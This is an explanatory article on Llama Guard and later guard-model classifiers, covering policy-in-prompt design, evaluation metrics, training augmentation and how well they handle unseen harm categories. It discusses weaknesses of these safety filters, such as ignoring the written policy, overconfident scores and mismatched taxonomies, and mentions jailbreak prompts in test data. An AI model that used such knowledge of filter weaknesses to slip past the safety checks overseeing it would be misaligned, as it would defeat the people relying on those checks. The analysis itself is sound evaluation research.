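# Llama Guard and later safety classifiers: how well they handle harm categories they were not trained on

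## What a guard model does and what "unseen category" can mean

A guard model is a language model trained to classify chatbot messages as safe or unsafe. It runs beside the chatbot as a filter, and when it flags a message, the surrounding software can block the exchange, log it or send a stock refusal. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, was one of the first. Its input includes both the message and a written list of harm categories. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Llama Guard* that users with other rules could therefore substitute their own list without retraining the model. Developers make a similar claim for several later guard models. How far the claim holds depends a good deal on how the new category differs from those the model was trained on, and on how one measures success.

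A taxonomy is a list of harm categories. A guideline is the text that specifies which content is allowed and which is forbidden within one category. A taxonomy and its guidelines together make up a policy.

### Judging a message and judging a reply

A guard model can run twice in each exchange. Prompt classification checks the user's message before the chatbot answers, and response classification checks the answer before the user sees it. These are different tasks because users mostly ask for things and chatbots mostly supply them. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer breaks the rule against helping people plan crimes. If a user asks for bomb instructions and the chatbot declines, the prompt is unsafe but the response is safe.

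A single definition of harm therefore does not work for both user input and model output. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, defines harmful input as raising harmful topics or trying to draw out an unsafe answer, and harmful output as delivering harmful information or advice. Its jailbreak category, which covers prompts that try to get the chatbot to ignore its instructions, applies only to input.

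The distinction also complicates building datasets. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) had annotators label whole conversations, so an "unsafe" label could come from the user's turn alone. It had three language models vote on the replies so that a refusal would count as safe.

### Moderation tools before Llama Guard

In 2023 a chatbot developer who wanted a filter would probably have borrowed one from social media. Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, had scored comments for publishers since 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). A developer sent in a short text and got back numbers between 0 and 1 for toxicity and a few related attributes, such as insult, threat and profanity. Developers couldn't add their own rules, so a given sentence got the same score in every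 setting. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives the service's last day as December 31, 2026.

The attributes were part of the network. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which an encoder turns the text into a list of numbers and a final layer turns that list into a fixed set of scores, one per attribute. To handle new types of toxicity, such as covert insults or hate that uses emoji, Lees and colleagues fine-tuned the model on labelled examples of each.

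OpenAI's moderation API had the same limitation. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced the last layer of a GPT model with eight small networks, or heads. Five covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and three covered the most severe forms of sexual content, hate and violence. Adding a ninth category would have required another head and labelled examples to train it, and the examples are harder to get. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, so labelling 10,000 random prompts would yield about four examples on average. The team started with self-harm texts generated by GPT-3, then used each version of the classifier to find real messages worth labelling.

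A customer of the API could do none of this. OpenAI later added categories, but *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) still lists the company's newer moderation model among the tools with pre-defined policies.

### A policy as part of the input

A fixed classifier computes $f(x)$ from the text $x$ alone and returns one score for each category its makers chose. A guard model that also takes a written policy $P$ as input computes $f(x, P)$, so an operator can change the rules by editing $P$.

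The correct label for a piece of content also depends on the policy being applied. Chakrabarti and colleagues contrast a broad hate speech policy that forbids microaggressions against many groups with a narrow one that forbids only violent threats against a few. A snide remark about immigrants would violate the first but not the second.

However, the design does not guarantee that $f(x, P)$ depends much on $P$. If every training example about drugs is labelled "unsafe", a model can learn to predict "unsafe" from drug words and make little use of the policy in the prompt. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper from Ant Group, describes this shortcut and concludes that putting a new policy in the prompt may not change the model's judgement. This shortcut causes most of the difficulty in testing guard models on unseen categories.

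### Precision, recall and the threshold

Suppose 100 messages arrive and 20 of them are unsafe. The guard model flags 16, of which 12 really are unsafe. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, 12/16 = 0.75. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the guard model flagged, 12/20 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

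Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 0.88 here (12 correct flags plus 76 safe messages left alone), but a filter that never flagged anything would still reach 0.80. In real traffic, unsafe messages are usually much rarer than one in five, so that filter's accuracy would be even higher. Markov and colleagues audited their human annotators with F1 instead of plain agreement for this reason.

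Most guard models can also give a score, such as the probability they assign to the word "unsafe". The operator picks a threshold, and everything above it counts as unsafe. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. With the same 100 messages, it might go like this:

| Threshold | Flagged | Of these, unsafe | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
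| Middle | 16 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Low | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The low threshold has the best F1, but it also blocks 12 harmless messages. That might be acceptable in a homework helper for children, but probably not in a writing assistant for crime novelists.

The choice of threshold can greatly change how many toxic messages a classifier catches. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collected 10,166 real user messages from the public demo of a chatbot called Vicuna. At its recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective had a recall of 0.027 on these messages, so it missed nearly all the toxic ones. In an earlier trial, the researchers had used a threshold of about 0.04 to set aside messages that nobody needed to check. This cut the annotation work by around 60% and missed only 1 of 48 toxic messages. OpenAI's API also missed most of the toxic messages, though fewer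 than Perspective, with precision of 0.84 and recall of 0.12. No threshold separated the toxic messages cleanly, but higher scores generally went with a higher chance of toxicity.

The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, does not depend on the choice of threshold. To compute it, one plots precision against recall at every possible threshold and measures the area under the curve. A model that ranks every unsafe text above every safe one gets 1. A model that ranks at random gets roughly the share of unsafe texts in the data, which is 0.20 in the example above and about 0.07 on ToxicChat. An AUPRC of 0.6 on one dataset is therefore not directly comparable to 0.6 on another with a different share of unsafe texts.

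AUPRC can overstate how well a guard model will work in practice on a new category, because it doesn't depend on choosing a single threshold. An operator who has just written a policy has no labelled examples for finding a good threshold, so they have to use the default or guess. The model may rank texts well under the new policy and still have a poor F1 at its default threshold, and that F1 is closer to what the operator will experience.

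Changing the threshold also cannot fix a mismatch in definitions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of Congress in which Perspective's toxicity score, compared with human judgements of political incivility, never got above an F1 of 0.33 at any threshold. When Markov and colleagues compared the two older tools, each tended to do best on data labelled with its own taxonomy. On hateful content in OpenAI's test set, the AUPRC was 0.80 for OpenAI's model and 0.69 for Perspective. On Jigsaw's own "toxic" label, it was 0.93 for OpenAI's model and 0.98 for Perspective.

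### Four kinds of unseen category

A policy is "seen" if the guard model was trained on it and "unseen" otherwise. But "unseen" covers several situations that place very different demands on the model. For example, a guard model might be trained on three categories: violence, illegal drugs and self-harm.

Suppose a new customer's policy has a category called "narcotics offences", and a user asks where to buy heroin. This is a renamed category, because the guard model was trained on the same harm under another name. The model will be right if it connects the new name with the old one, but also if it ignores the name.

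The next customer is a charity that works with drug users. Its policy also has a category for illegal drugs, but it permits advice on safer doses and forbids only help with buying or selling. A question about how long to wait between two doses of MDMA is unsafe under the training policy but safe under the charity's. This is a moved boundary, and the guard model's training makes it more likely to give the wrong answer. The boundary can also move outwards: a rehabilitation clinic might forbid a cheerful anecdote about cannabis that the training policy allowed. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) mentions a medical service that wants to restrict sexual content without blocking talk of anatomy.

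Now an election office adds a category for false information about voting, and a user requests a leaflet with the wrong polling date. No example in the fine-tuning data was about elections, so this harm is new, but only to the fine-tuning. The base model (the general language model that the developers turned into the guard model) was trained on a lot of text about elections and fraud, and the guard model may be able to draw on that.

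The last case is a domain rule, which is particular to one business or profession. For example, a furniture shop might forbid its chatbot to discuss competitors. If the chatbot tells a customer that a competitor sells the same sofa for less, it breaks the rule, though hardly anybody outside the shop would call the reply harmful. Such rules can still matter a lot to the company. Hoover and colleagues point to Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake, a risk far outside the usual harm categories.

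It can be hard to tell which kind of unseen category one is dealing with. Llama Guard's taxonomy has a catch-all for criminal planning that covers stealing a tiger, so a wildlife trafficking category may not be new to the model, even though it looks new. Settling such a case would require the training data. As Ghosh and colleagues note, Meta has not released the data behind the Llama Guard models, so outsiders have to infer from category names what training covered.

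### New wording, languages and styles are a separate problem

In all four cases the policy changes. A guard model can also fail when the policy stays the same but the text changes, for example, when a user writes "D3ath" for "death", switches to Hindi halfway through a sentence, or puts a request inside a short story. Lees and colleagues tested these problems separately, treating disguised spellings, mixed languages and unfamiliar sources of text as questions of robustness, and new types of toxicity as a question of adaptation.

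Other studies change both the policy and the style of text at once. Lin and colleagues trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on six older toxicity datasets combined and got an F1 of 0.43 on ToxicChat, their dataset of chatbot messages. The same model trained on half of ToxicChat reached 0.72. They attribute the gap to the difference in material, since people post opinions on social media but ask chatbots questions and give them orders. That surely explains part of the gap, but the older datasets also had their own definitions of toxicity, and we can't tell from the two scores how much each difference contributed.

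### Scoring well without reading the policy

If the election office tested its guard model on 50 requests for fraudulent leaflets and 50 requests for recipes, a model that had learned a general signal of bad intent could get a perfect score without using the new guideline. Many tests on unseen categories are similar. They score only the safe/unsafe decision, and their safe texts differ from the unsafe ones in obvious ways. *PolicyMem* (2026) provides some direct evidence for such a general signal, since unsafe texts still stood out from safe ones after the researchers removed the relevant taxonomy from the system.

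The usual scoring method can credit a tool for flagging a text under the wrong category. To compare tools with different taxonomies, Inan and colleagues used each older tool's highest score in any category as its overall score. A text about suicide that sets off the hate detector therefore counts as a correct detection. The method is reasonable for such comparisons, but it doesn't show whether a tool can identify the category in question.

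A guard model's general sense of harm helps more with some of the four kinds of unseen category than with others. It is enough for most renamed categories and may help a lot with new harms. It misleads the model when a boundary has moved, at least where the new policy permits something the old one banned. It is nearly useless for domain rules, because the text they forbid is usually harmless. A guard model can therefore score well on average on "unseen categories" if the test consists mainly of renamed categories and new harms.

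Category naming is a harder test, in which the guard model has to say which category an unsafe text violates. One version puts a single category in the prompt and counts all other texts as safe, including those that violate other categories, so a model that flags everything harmful makes mistakes. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard this way. For the older tools, they instead removed the texts that violate other categories, and they warn that this can inflate the scores because it removes the difficult negatives. Category naming can also be too strict. OpenAI's taxonomy separates hate, threatening hate and violence, and a model that picks a category close to the right one has still mostly understood the text.

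The most direct test gives the model the same text under two policies, one that forbids it and one that permits it. A model that ignores the policy must return the same verdict both times, so it gets exactly one of the two right. If it flags everything, its precision is 0.50 and its recall is 1.00. Its F1 is then 0.67, the same as for the fairly sensible filter in the worked example, although it has not got a single pair right. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to 265 images, 262 of which appear under both a policy that blocks them and one that allows them. It also reports a paired score that gives credit only for handling the switch between policies. One small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored almost exactly as a flag-everything model would on the half of the test that used familiar types of policy, with an accuracy of 50%, an F1 of 0.66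 and a paired score of 2 out of 100.

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) use a variant that needs no second policy. They take a text that breaks one or more rules, delete only those rules from the policy, and check whether the verdict changes to safe. The guard model DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to safe in only 36% of cases.

### The datasets that recur

The same few datasets appear in nearly every comparison of guard models, and their labels limit which of these tests researchers can run. OpenAI Moderation, which Markov and colleagues released, has 1,680 texts labelled with OpenAI's eight categories. The texts come from web pages and language models, although researchers routinely treat them as user prompts. ToxicChat has real user prompts, 7.1% of them toxic. Its labels record only whether a prompt is toxic, so researchers cannot use it to test whether a guard model names the right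 category. Aegis 2.0, from NVIDIA, has 34,248 samples, some single prompts and some prompts with replies, labelled under 12 core categories and 9 finer ones.

WildGuardTest is the test portion of WildGuardMix, a collection of about 92,000 largely synthetic samples with separate labels for prompts and replies. Ghosh and colleagues describe its labels as binary, while Hoover and colleagues say they include fine-grained harm categories. HarmBench is a smaller, evaluation-only set that includes adversarial prompts, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses it for both prompt and response classification. Each of the five datasets was labelled under one policy, so anyone who wants to judge the texts under a second policy has to write it and relabel them.

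## Llama Guard: how it was built to read its categories from the prompt

Llama Guard is a version of Llama 2 7B, a general language model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify messages. Its prompt contains the policy and the conversation and ends with a request for a verdict. The model then generates "safe" or "unsafe" as the next word.

### The input and the output

Inan and colleagues build the input from four parts. An opening sentence asks the model to check for unsafe content in either "User" or "Agent" messages. That word appears again near the end, and changing it from "User" to "Agent" switches the model from prompt classification to response classification. The guidelines follow, as a numbered list of categories with a plain description of what is safe and unsafe in each. The conversation comes next and can have one turn or several. For prompt classification, the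 operator has to leave out the chatbot's reply, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which gives the exact template.

The last part is the output format. On the first line the model must write "safe" or "unsafe". If the text is unsafe, a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, each the letter O followed by the category's number in the list. In the conversation about buying a tiger, criminal planning is third on the list, so the correct output is "safe" for the user's question, and "unsafe" followed by "O3" for the chatbot's suggestion to steal one.

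The list that Meta used in training has six categories. Each guideline has a "should not" part and a "can" part. In shortened form:

| Code | Category | Should not | Can |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | Violence and Hate | Help plan violence; demean people for their race, religion and so on | Discuss violence in history |
| O2 | Sexual Content | Hold erotic conversations | Give advice on sexual health |
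| O3 | Criminal Planning | Help with theft, kidnapping or fraud | Explain how crimes happen, without a usable plan |
| O4 | Guns and Illegal Weapons | Help with weapons crimes | Argue for or against gun ownership |
| O5 | Regulated or Controlled Substances | Encourage or assist the use of drugs, tobacco or alcohol | Describe what a drug contains and does |
| O6 | Self-Harm | Describe methods; romanticise suicide | Give statistics and general information |

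The self-harm category also has a "should" part, which requires replies to point to health resources when a user hints at wanting to hurt themselves. Even a kind reply counts as unsafe if it leaves them out.

Meta published two versions of these guidelines, and they sometimes differ on what counts as unsafe. In the paper, the drugs category covers help with consuming alcohol or tobacco illegally. The prompt template mentions legality only for making regulated substances and forbids any help with using them, including alcohol, so a wine recommendation would be unsafe under a literal reading.

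Llama Guard's output needs very few words. *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version compressed to run on phones. The Meta team cut its output layer from about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 20: "safe", "unsafe", the numbers 1 to 14 and four others, such as the comma. These are enough because the output never includes an explanation of the verdict. The short output saves compute and time, but an operator who edits a guideline can't tell from it whether the model used the edit.

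### A score from the first word

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a number for every token it could write, and a higher number makes that token more likely. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn the numbers for "safe" and "unsafe" into a probability:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

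Here $z$ is the number that the model assigns to each word. The score depends only on the difference between the two numbers. It is 0.5 when they are equal, 0.90 when the number for "unsafe" is higher by 2.2, and 0.99 when it is higher by 4.6. Choosing the more likely of the two words is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5.

The model produces this score before it names a category, so the score covers the whole list. To get a score for one category, the operator puts only that category in the prompt. The suggestion to steal a tiger should score near 0 if the list contains only Sexual Content, and near 1 if it contains only Criminal Planning. Six such prompts give six separate scores, much as the fixed heads of OpenAI's moderation model do, but the operator picks the categories and has to run the model six times for each message.

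Llama Guard's scores are a poor guide to how far to trust its verdicts. When Liu and colleagues ran it on the prompts in WildGuardMix's test set, its confidence in most verdicts was between 90% and 100%. They also found that, over seven sets of prompts, the gap between its confidence and the share of its verdicts that were right averaged 28.5 percentage points. On harmful requests from HarmBench, the gap was 68.1 points. *Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026), which proposes a better-calibrated guard model, reports the same kind of overconfidence in the newer Qwen3Guard. When most scores are close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 changes few verdicts, so the operator has little room to correct for a policy that is stricter or looser than the one in training.

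### Where the training examples came from

Most of the prompts came from Anthropic, which had released 38,961 conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot give harmful replies. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to write to the chatbot, and gave them a short list of example topics but let them choose their own. Meta's team kept only the first message of each conversation it used. An internal Llama model wrote new replies, some cooperative and some refusals. Meta's in-house red team, which probes models for harmful behaviour, then labelled every prompt and reply as safe or unsafe and gave each a category.

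Meta's accounts of the data differ a little. According to its model card, some prompts also came from the company's own red-teamers, and the company used jailbreaks to get harmful replies from the Llama model. Fedorov and colleagues credit the prompts to the dataset behind *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an earlier Anthropic paper. Crowdworkers on that project also tried to draw out harmful replies, so the material would be similar whichever account is right.

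| Category | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal Planning | 3,915 | 4,292 |
| Violence and Hate | 1,750 | 1,909 |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | 566 | 581 |
| Sexual Content | 283 | 347 |
| Guns and Illegal Weapons | 166 | 222 |
| Self-Harm | 89 | 96 |
| Safe | 7,228 | 6,550 |

Both columns add up to 13,997, so each text has exactly one label, even though the output format allows several. Unsafe replies outnumber unsafe prompts by 678, which means at least 678 safe prompts received unsafe replies, as in the tiger conversation.

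The counts are uneven, with 44 criminal-planning prompts for every one on self-harm. One reason is that criminal planning is a catch-all for crimes that fit no other category. Another is that self-harm was among the less common topics in the source data, judging by a sample of 1,000 attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers tag. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of all the attacks, so the coverage depends heavily on what those 50 people thought to try. For example, none of the attacks tried to get the chatbot to write harmful code. Unless Meta's own red-teamers filled that gap, malicious code was a new harm for Llama Guard.

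Inan and colleagues randomly assigned three quarters of the examples to fine-tuning and one quarter to evaluation. That left about 10,500 for fine-tuning, of which roughly 67 had a self-harm prompt. They chose the smallest Llama 2 model to keep running costs down and trained it on eight GPUs for 500 steps, or about one pass over the data. The dataset is small by later standards. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark paper that compares guard models, lists 86,759 training samples for WildGuard and 514,617 for NemotronGuard.

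Fedorov and colleagues explain that fine-tuning adjusts Llama Guard models only for errors in the output. The guidelines are in the input, so they influence what the model learns only if using them helps it output the correct "safe" or "unsafe" label or category code.

### Dropping and renumbering the categories

Inan and colleagues varied the list of categories in the training prompts, because a model that always saw the same six categories in the same order could learn to classify text without using the list. In some examples they dropped a random number of categories that the text did not violate. In others they dropped all the categories it did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers from one example to the next and adjusted the target codes to match.

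Suppose that the tiger conversation was one of the training examples and that the team renumbered the list after each drop. The task is to judge the chatbot's reply, "Go to the zoo, steal one." The type of classification, the conversation and the format instructions stay the same throughout, and the guideline under each heading is always the one from training. Only the list and the target change:

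| Version | Categories in the prompt | Target output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | O1 Violence and Hate; O2 Sexual Content; O3 Criminal Planning; O4 Guns and Illegal Weapons; O5 Regulated or Controlled Substances; O6 Self-Harm | unsafe, O3 |
| Three unviolated categories dropped | O1 Violence and Hate; O2 Criminal Planning; O3 Self-Harm | unsafe, O2 |
| Violated category dropped | O1 Violence and Hate; O2 Sexual Content; O3 Guns and Illegal Weapons; O4 Regulated or Controlled Substances; O5 Self-Harm | safe |
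| All six shuffled | O1 Self-Harm; O2 Guns and Illegal Weapons; O3 Sexual Content; O4 Violence and Hate; O5 Criminal Planning; O6 Regulated or Controlled Substances | unsafe, O5 |

The user's question about buying a tiger breaks no rule, so its target is "safe" under every list.

Shuffling prevents the model from learning that theft is always "O3". To write the right code, it has to find criminal planning in the current list. But this affects only the second line of the output. The first line is "unsafe" in the original, in the shuffled version and in the version with three categories missing, so a model that ignored the list would still get that line right.

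The version without criminal planning ties the verdict to the policy because the same reply now has the opposite label. A model that ignores the list must get either this example or the original wrong. Meta's published fine-tuning tool includes this change as an option. *toxicchat dataset*, a script on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses the tool and contains a stock explanation for the new label, that anything risky about the reply belongs to categories outside the current list. But the script switches this option off, along with the other augmentation and the shuffling. A developer who fine-tunes Llama Guard further with such settings leaves out the only part of the recipe that makes the verdict depend on the list.

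Inan and colleagues don't report how often they applied each change, and they didn't train a version without the changes, so their paper doesn't show how much the second augmentation helped.

### What the training rewards

One can write the target for every training example as a single rule. Let $c(x)$ be the category that the red team gave to text $x$, and let $L$ be the list of categories in the prompt:

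$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} \text{unsafe, plus the code of } c(x) \text{ in } L & \text{if } c(x) \text{ is in } L \\ \text{safe} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A model can follow this rule by recognising which of six familiar harms a text contains and finding the matching heading in the prompt, without reading the guideline under it. There are 1,956 ways to choose and order one or more of the six categories, but all the resulting prompts are built from the same six blocks of text.

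So the training directly prepares Llama Guard for one kind of policy change, removing a known category. A site for erotic fiction could delete Sexual Content from the list and reasonably hope that the model would stop flagging sex scenes. But the drug charity from the earlier example wants to keep the drugs category and permit advice on safer doses, and no training example contains an altered guideline. The training examples also contain no newly written categories, such as the election office's rule about false voting information.

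Training also changes labels only from "unsafe" to "safe", by dropping categories. It never adds a rule that makes a harmless text unsafe. Any remarks about a competitor's sofas in the training data were therefore labeled "safe" under every list, so the model was never trained to label them "unsafe", as a furniture shop that forbids them would need.

The second augmentation could make the model worse at handling renamed categories. Llama Guard's training included drug requests with the drugs category missing from the list, and the correct answer to those was "safe". Suppose an operator renames the drugs category "narcotics offences". If Llama Guard fails to connect the new heading with the old one, it has learned to label a request for heroin "safe". A model that ignored the list would still flag the request correctly.

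Some of the new labels on the relabelled examples probably also contradict the guidelines still in the prompt. For example, the red team would have labelled a request for help buying a gun illegally as Guns and Illegal Weapons. Dropping that category changes the target to "safe", but the prompt may still include Criminal Planning, whose guideline forbids helping people engage in crime. The paper limits Criminal Planning to crimes that fit no other category, but the guideline text on Meta's page omits this restriction. A model that followed that text would answer "unsafe", and training would push it towards "safe". The wine recommendation has the same problem if the red team labelled by the paper's definition while the prompt contained the stricter one. It's hard to know how many such examples there were, but each one trains the model to rely on a category's heading over its guideline text.

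Llama Guard may still be able to follow a new guideline. Llama 2 learned a great deal about what written descriptions mean before Meta fine-tuned it, and 500 steps at a low learning rate may have left most of that intact. Inan and colleagues rely on this when they propose giving the model new category names and descriptions, either zero-shot or with two to four examples per category. They report some success with policies it was not trained on. Meta's page offers the template as a starting point for custom categories. *TRACE*, however, lists Llama Guard among the guard models that don't support user-defined categories.

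The more direct approach would have been to train on edited guidelines, so that the same message received different verdicts under the same heading. Meta did change its training method for Llama Guard 2. One of the model's developers writes in *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, a Hugging Face discussion thread, that the team created synthetic training data to make the model more adaptable.

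## Llama Guard's own tests on other taxonomies

In 2023 Inan and colleagues concluded that Llama Guard had "a high degree of adaptability" to other taxonomies, and that adapting it by changing the prompt was effective and took few resources. They based this on tests with two public datasets, OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, and on a fine-tuning experiment. For comparison, they also tested the model on the quarter of Meta's data held out from training.

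In the main comparison, Llama Guard's prompt contained the dataset's own categories with short descriptions and no examples. The scores are AUPRC:

| | Meta's test set, prompts | Meta's test set, replies | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's API | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |
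| Random ranking | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The last row is the share of unsafe texts in each dataset. For the two public datasets, it uses the counts from *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024), which compares 13 moderation models on 40 datasets.

Llama Guard's scores on Meta's test set show that it learned its own policy well, but they are not evidence about other policies, because the same red team labelled the training and test texts under the same six categories. On OpenAI's set, Llama Guard scored close to a classifier that OpenAI had built for that set's taxonomy, and on ToxicChat it beat both older tools. These two results are impressive for a small model with about 10,500 training examples, but they are weaker evidence of adaptation than they seem.

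### Scoring across mismatched taxonomies

Some categories appear in only one of the two taxonomies, such as guns in Meta's and harassment in OpenAI's. Markov and colleagues had handled such mismatches by pairing categories wherever they could. Inan and colleagues decided against this because some categories have no counterpart, and because two categories with the same name can cover different content.

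The tests scored only the safe/unsafe decision, using each older tool's highest category score and Llama Guard's single score for the whole list of categories. A tool therefore got credit for flagging an unsafe text even if it chose the wrong category.

For single categories, Llama Guard was scored one-vs-all, meaning that the prompt listed one category and texts that violated only other categories counted as safe. On Meta's data, the older tools were scored one-vs-benign, which is easier because it leaves those texts out.

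The choice of scoring method can change the result greatly. Meta's full dataset has 89 self-harm prompts, 6,680 prompts that are unsafe for other reasons and 7,228 safe ones. A classifier that separated harmful prompts from safe ones perfectly but couldn't tell one harm from another would have a one-vs-benign AUPRC of 1 for self-harm. Its one-vs-all AUPRC would be about 0.013, because the 89 self-harm prompts would be scattered at random among the 6,769 unsafe ones.

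Llama Guard did well on the harder one-vs-all test when it used its own categories. Its scores for prompts ranged from 0.692 for Sexual Content to 0.944 for Regulated or Controlled Substances. So it could restrict its verdict to a single category it was trained on, as dropping categories during training should have taught it to do.

OpenAI's API scored 0.035 on guns and 0.085 on drugs, even with the easier method. Random ranking would have scored roughly 0.02 and 0.07. At a threshold of 0.5, the API caught fewer than 1% of the drug prompts. These results are a useful reference point for how a fixed classifier performs on harms that are actually missing from its taxonomy.

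### How much the new category text added

Inan and colleagues ran Llama Guard on OpenAI's set with three different prompts:

| Policy in the prompt | AUPRC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard's own categories | 0.837 | |
| OpenAI's categories | 0.847 | 0.010 |
| OpenAI's categories, descriptions and examples | 0.872 | 0.025 |

OpenAI's API scored 0.856, so Llama Guard overtook it only with the examples.

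Llama Guard achieved most of its score without any adaptation. Random ranking scores 0.31 on this dataset. Llama Guard scored 0.53 above that with its own categories and 0.56 above it with the best prompt. The new category text accounts for less than 2% of the final margin over chance, and the examples account for about 4%.

A gain of 0.010 is also hard to tell from noise. The dataset has about 520 unsafe texts, so by a rough calculation each score has a standard error of around 0.016. Comparing two prompts on the same texts is less noisy, but the Llama Guard paper gives no error bars. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) independently tested Llama Guard with its default instructions and reported 0.847, which Meta's team had reached only with OpenAI's categories. It also reported 0.870 for OpenAI's API, compared with 0.856 from Meta's team. Small differences in set-up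 between the two teams seem to matter about as much as the new policy text did.

The small gain has two possible explanations. Llama Guard may have made little use of the new list and judged the texts by a general notion of harm. Or it may have followed the list closely, but the two policies agree on nearly every text in the set, so even following it perfectly would have produced only a small gain. Prompting the model with a list of categories that none of the texts violates, such as tax fraud and wildlife trafficking, could have helped to distinguish these explanations. A model that follows its list should give every text a low score, and its AUPRC should fall sharply. Inan and colleagues report no such run.

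A detector that is given no policy can do as well on this dataset. Hu and colleagues built one by sending each user prompt to Llama 2 and recording the number that the model assigns to every possible first token of its reply. A weighted sum of those numbers gives the toxicity score. On OpenAI's set, the detector scored 0.858 with weights learned from ToxicChat and 0.875 with weights learned from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot prompts. The second score is slightly above Llama Guard's when it was given examples. A high score on this dataset therefore can't show whether Llama Guard used its list of categories.

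The examples helped more than the category text. Inan and colleagues used two to four per category, including safe texts that resemble unsafe ones, so an operator with eight categories would have to write or find 16 to 32. The gain of 0.025 could come from showing the model which texts violate the policy or from showing it what OpenAI's texts look like. Those texts come from web pages and language models, whereas Llama Guard had trained on chatbot conversations.

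Policy wording can have a much larger effect on other models. Bassani and Sanchez gave Mistral 7B Instruct, a general model without special training for moderation, two policies that overlapped heavily in content but differed in wording and structure. Its F1 on ToxicChat was 0.415 with one and 0.671 with the other. F1 depends on the threshold, so some of that difference may come from the model flagging more or less content rather than ranking it better. A large change in score after a change in policy text therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has learned a new rule.

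### Results for single categories

Llama Guard's one-vs-all scores on OpenAI's categories were lower than its overall score on the same texts. Inan and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the taxonomies. OpenAI separates hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, while Llama Guard learned all of these as a single category. If the prompt contains only OpenAI's hate category and the text is a violent threat with no hateful content, the correct answer is "safe". Llama Guard was not trained to separate hate from violence, so it may well answer "unsafe". That answer would be correct in the overall score but a false alarm in the one-vs-all score.

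The Llama Guard paper also names three OpenAI categories for which Llama Guard's taxonomy had no specific guidance: sexual content involving minors, harassment, and graphic violence. The first was already partly covered, because Llama Guard's guideline on sexual content forbids anything sexually explicit, and the version in the paper mentions people who could be underage. A text in OpenAI's category for minors would therefore usually be unsafe under Llama Guard's own policy too. The new task is to distinguish it from other sexual content.

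On graphic violence, the two policies differ mostly in how broadly they define the category. OpenAI's violence category, as defined by Markov and colleagues, includes content that depicts violence, with extremely graphic depictions as a subcategory. Llama Guard's guideline is mainly about encouraging violence or helping to plan it, so a gory description that does neither could be safe under Meta's policy and unsafe under OpenAI's.

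Harassment is the category closest to a new harm for Llama Guard. OpenAI defines it as content that someone could use to torment or annoy a person in real life. Llama Guard's training covered hatred based on characteristics such as race or religion, but repeated cruel messages about a classmate's haircut would fit none of its six categories.

The mismatch probably explains only part of the low scores. OpenAI's classifier, which was trained on these categories, scored 0.970 for sexual content in 2022, but only 0.764 for sexual content involving minors, 0.619 for harassment and 0.606 for graphic violence. Some of these categories are hard to classify, or so rare in the dataset that a few false alarms greatly reduce precision. Adding examples to the prompt narrowed Llama Guard's gaps but didn't close them.

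### ToxicChat

ToxicChat is an even weaker test of a new taxonomy because it has no list of categories. Lin and colleagues took their definition of toxicity from earlier work on offensive language in social media. The dataset does contain one type of text that Llama Guard's taxonomy has no category for, which is jailbreaks. They make up about a quarter of the toxic prompts in the dataset's test half, according to the counts in Hu and colleagues.

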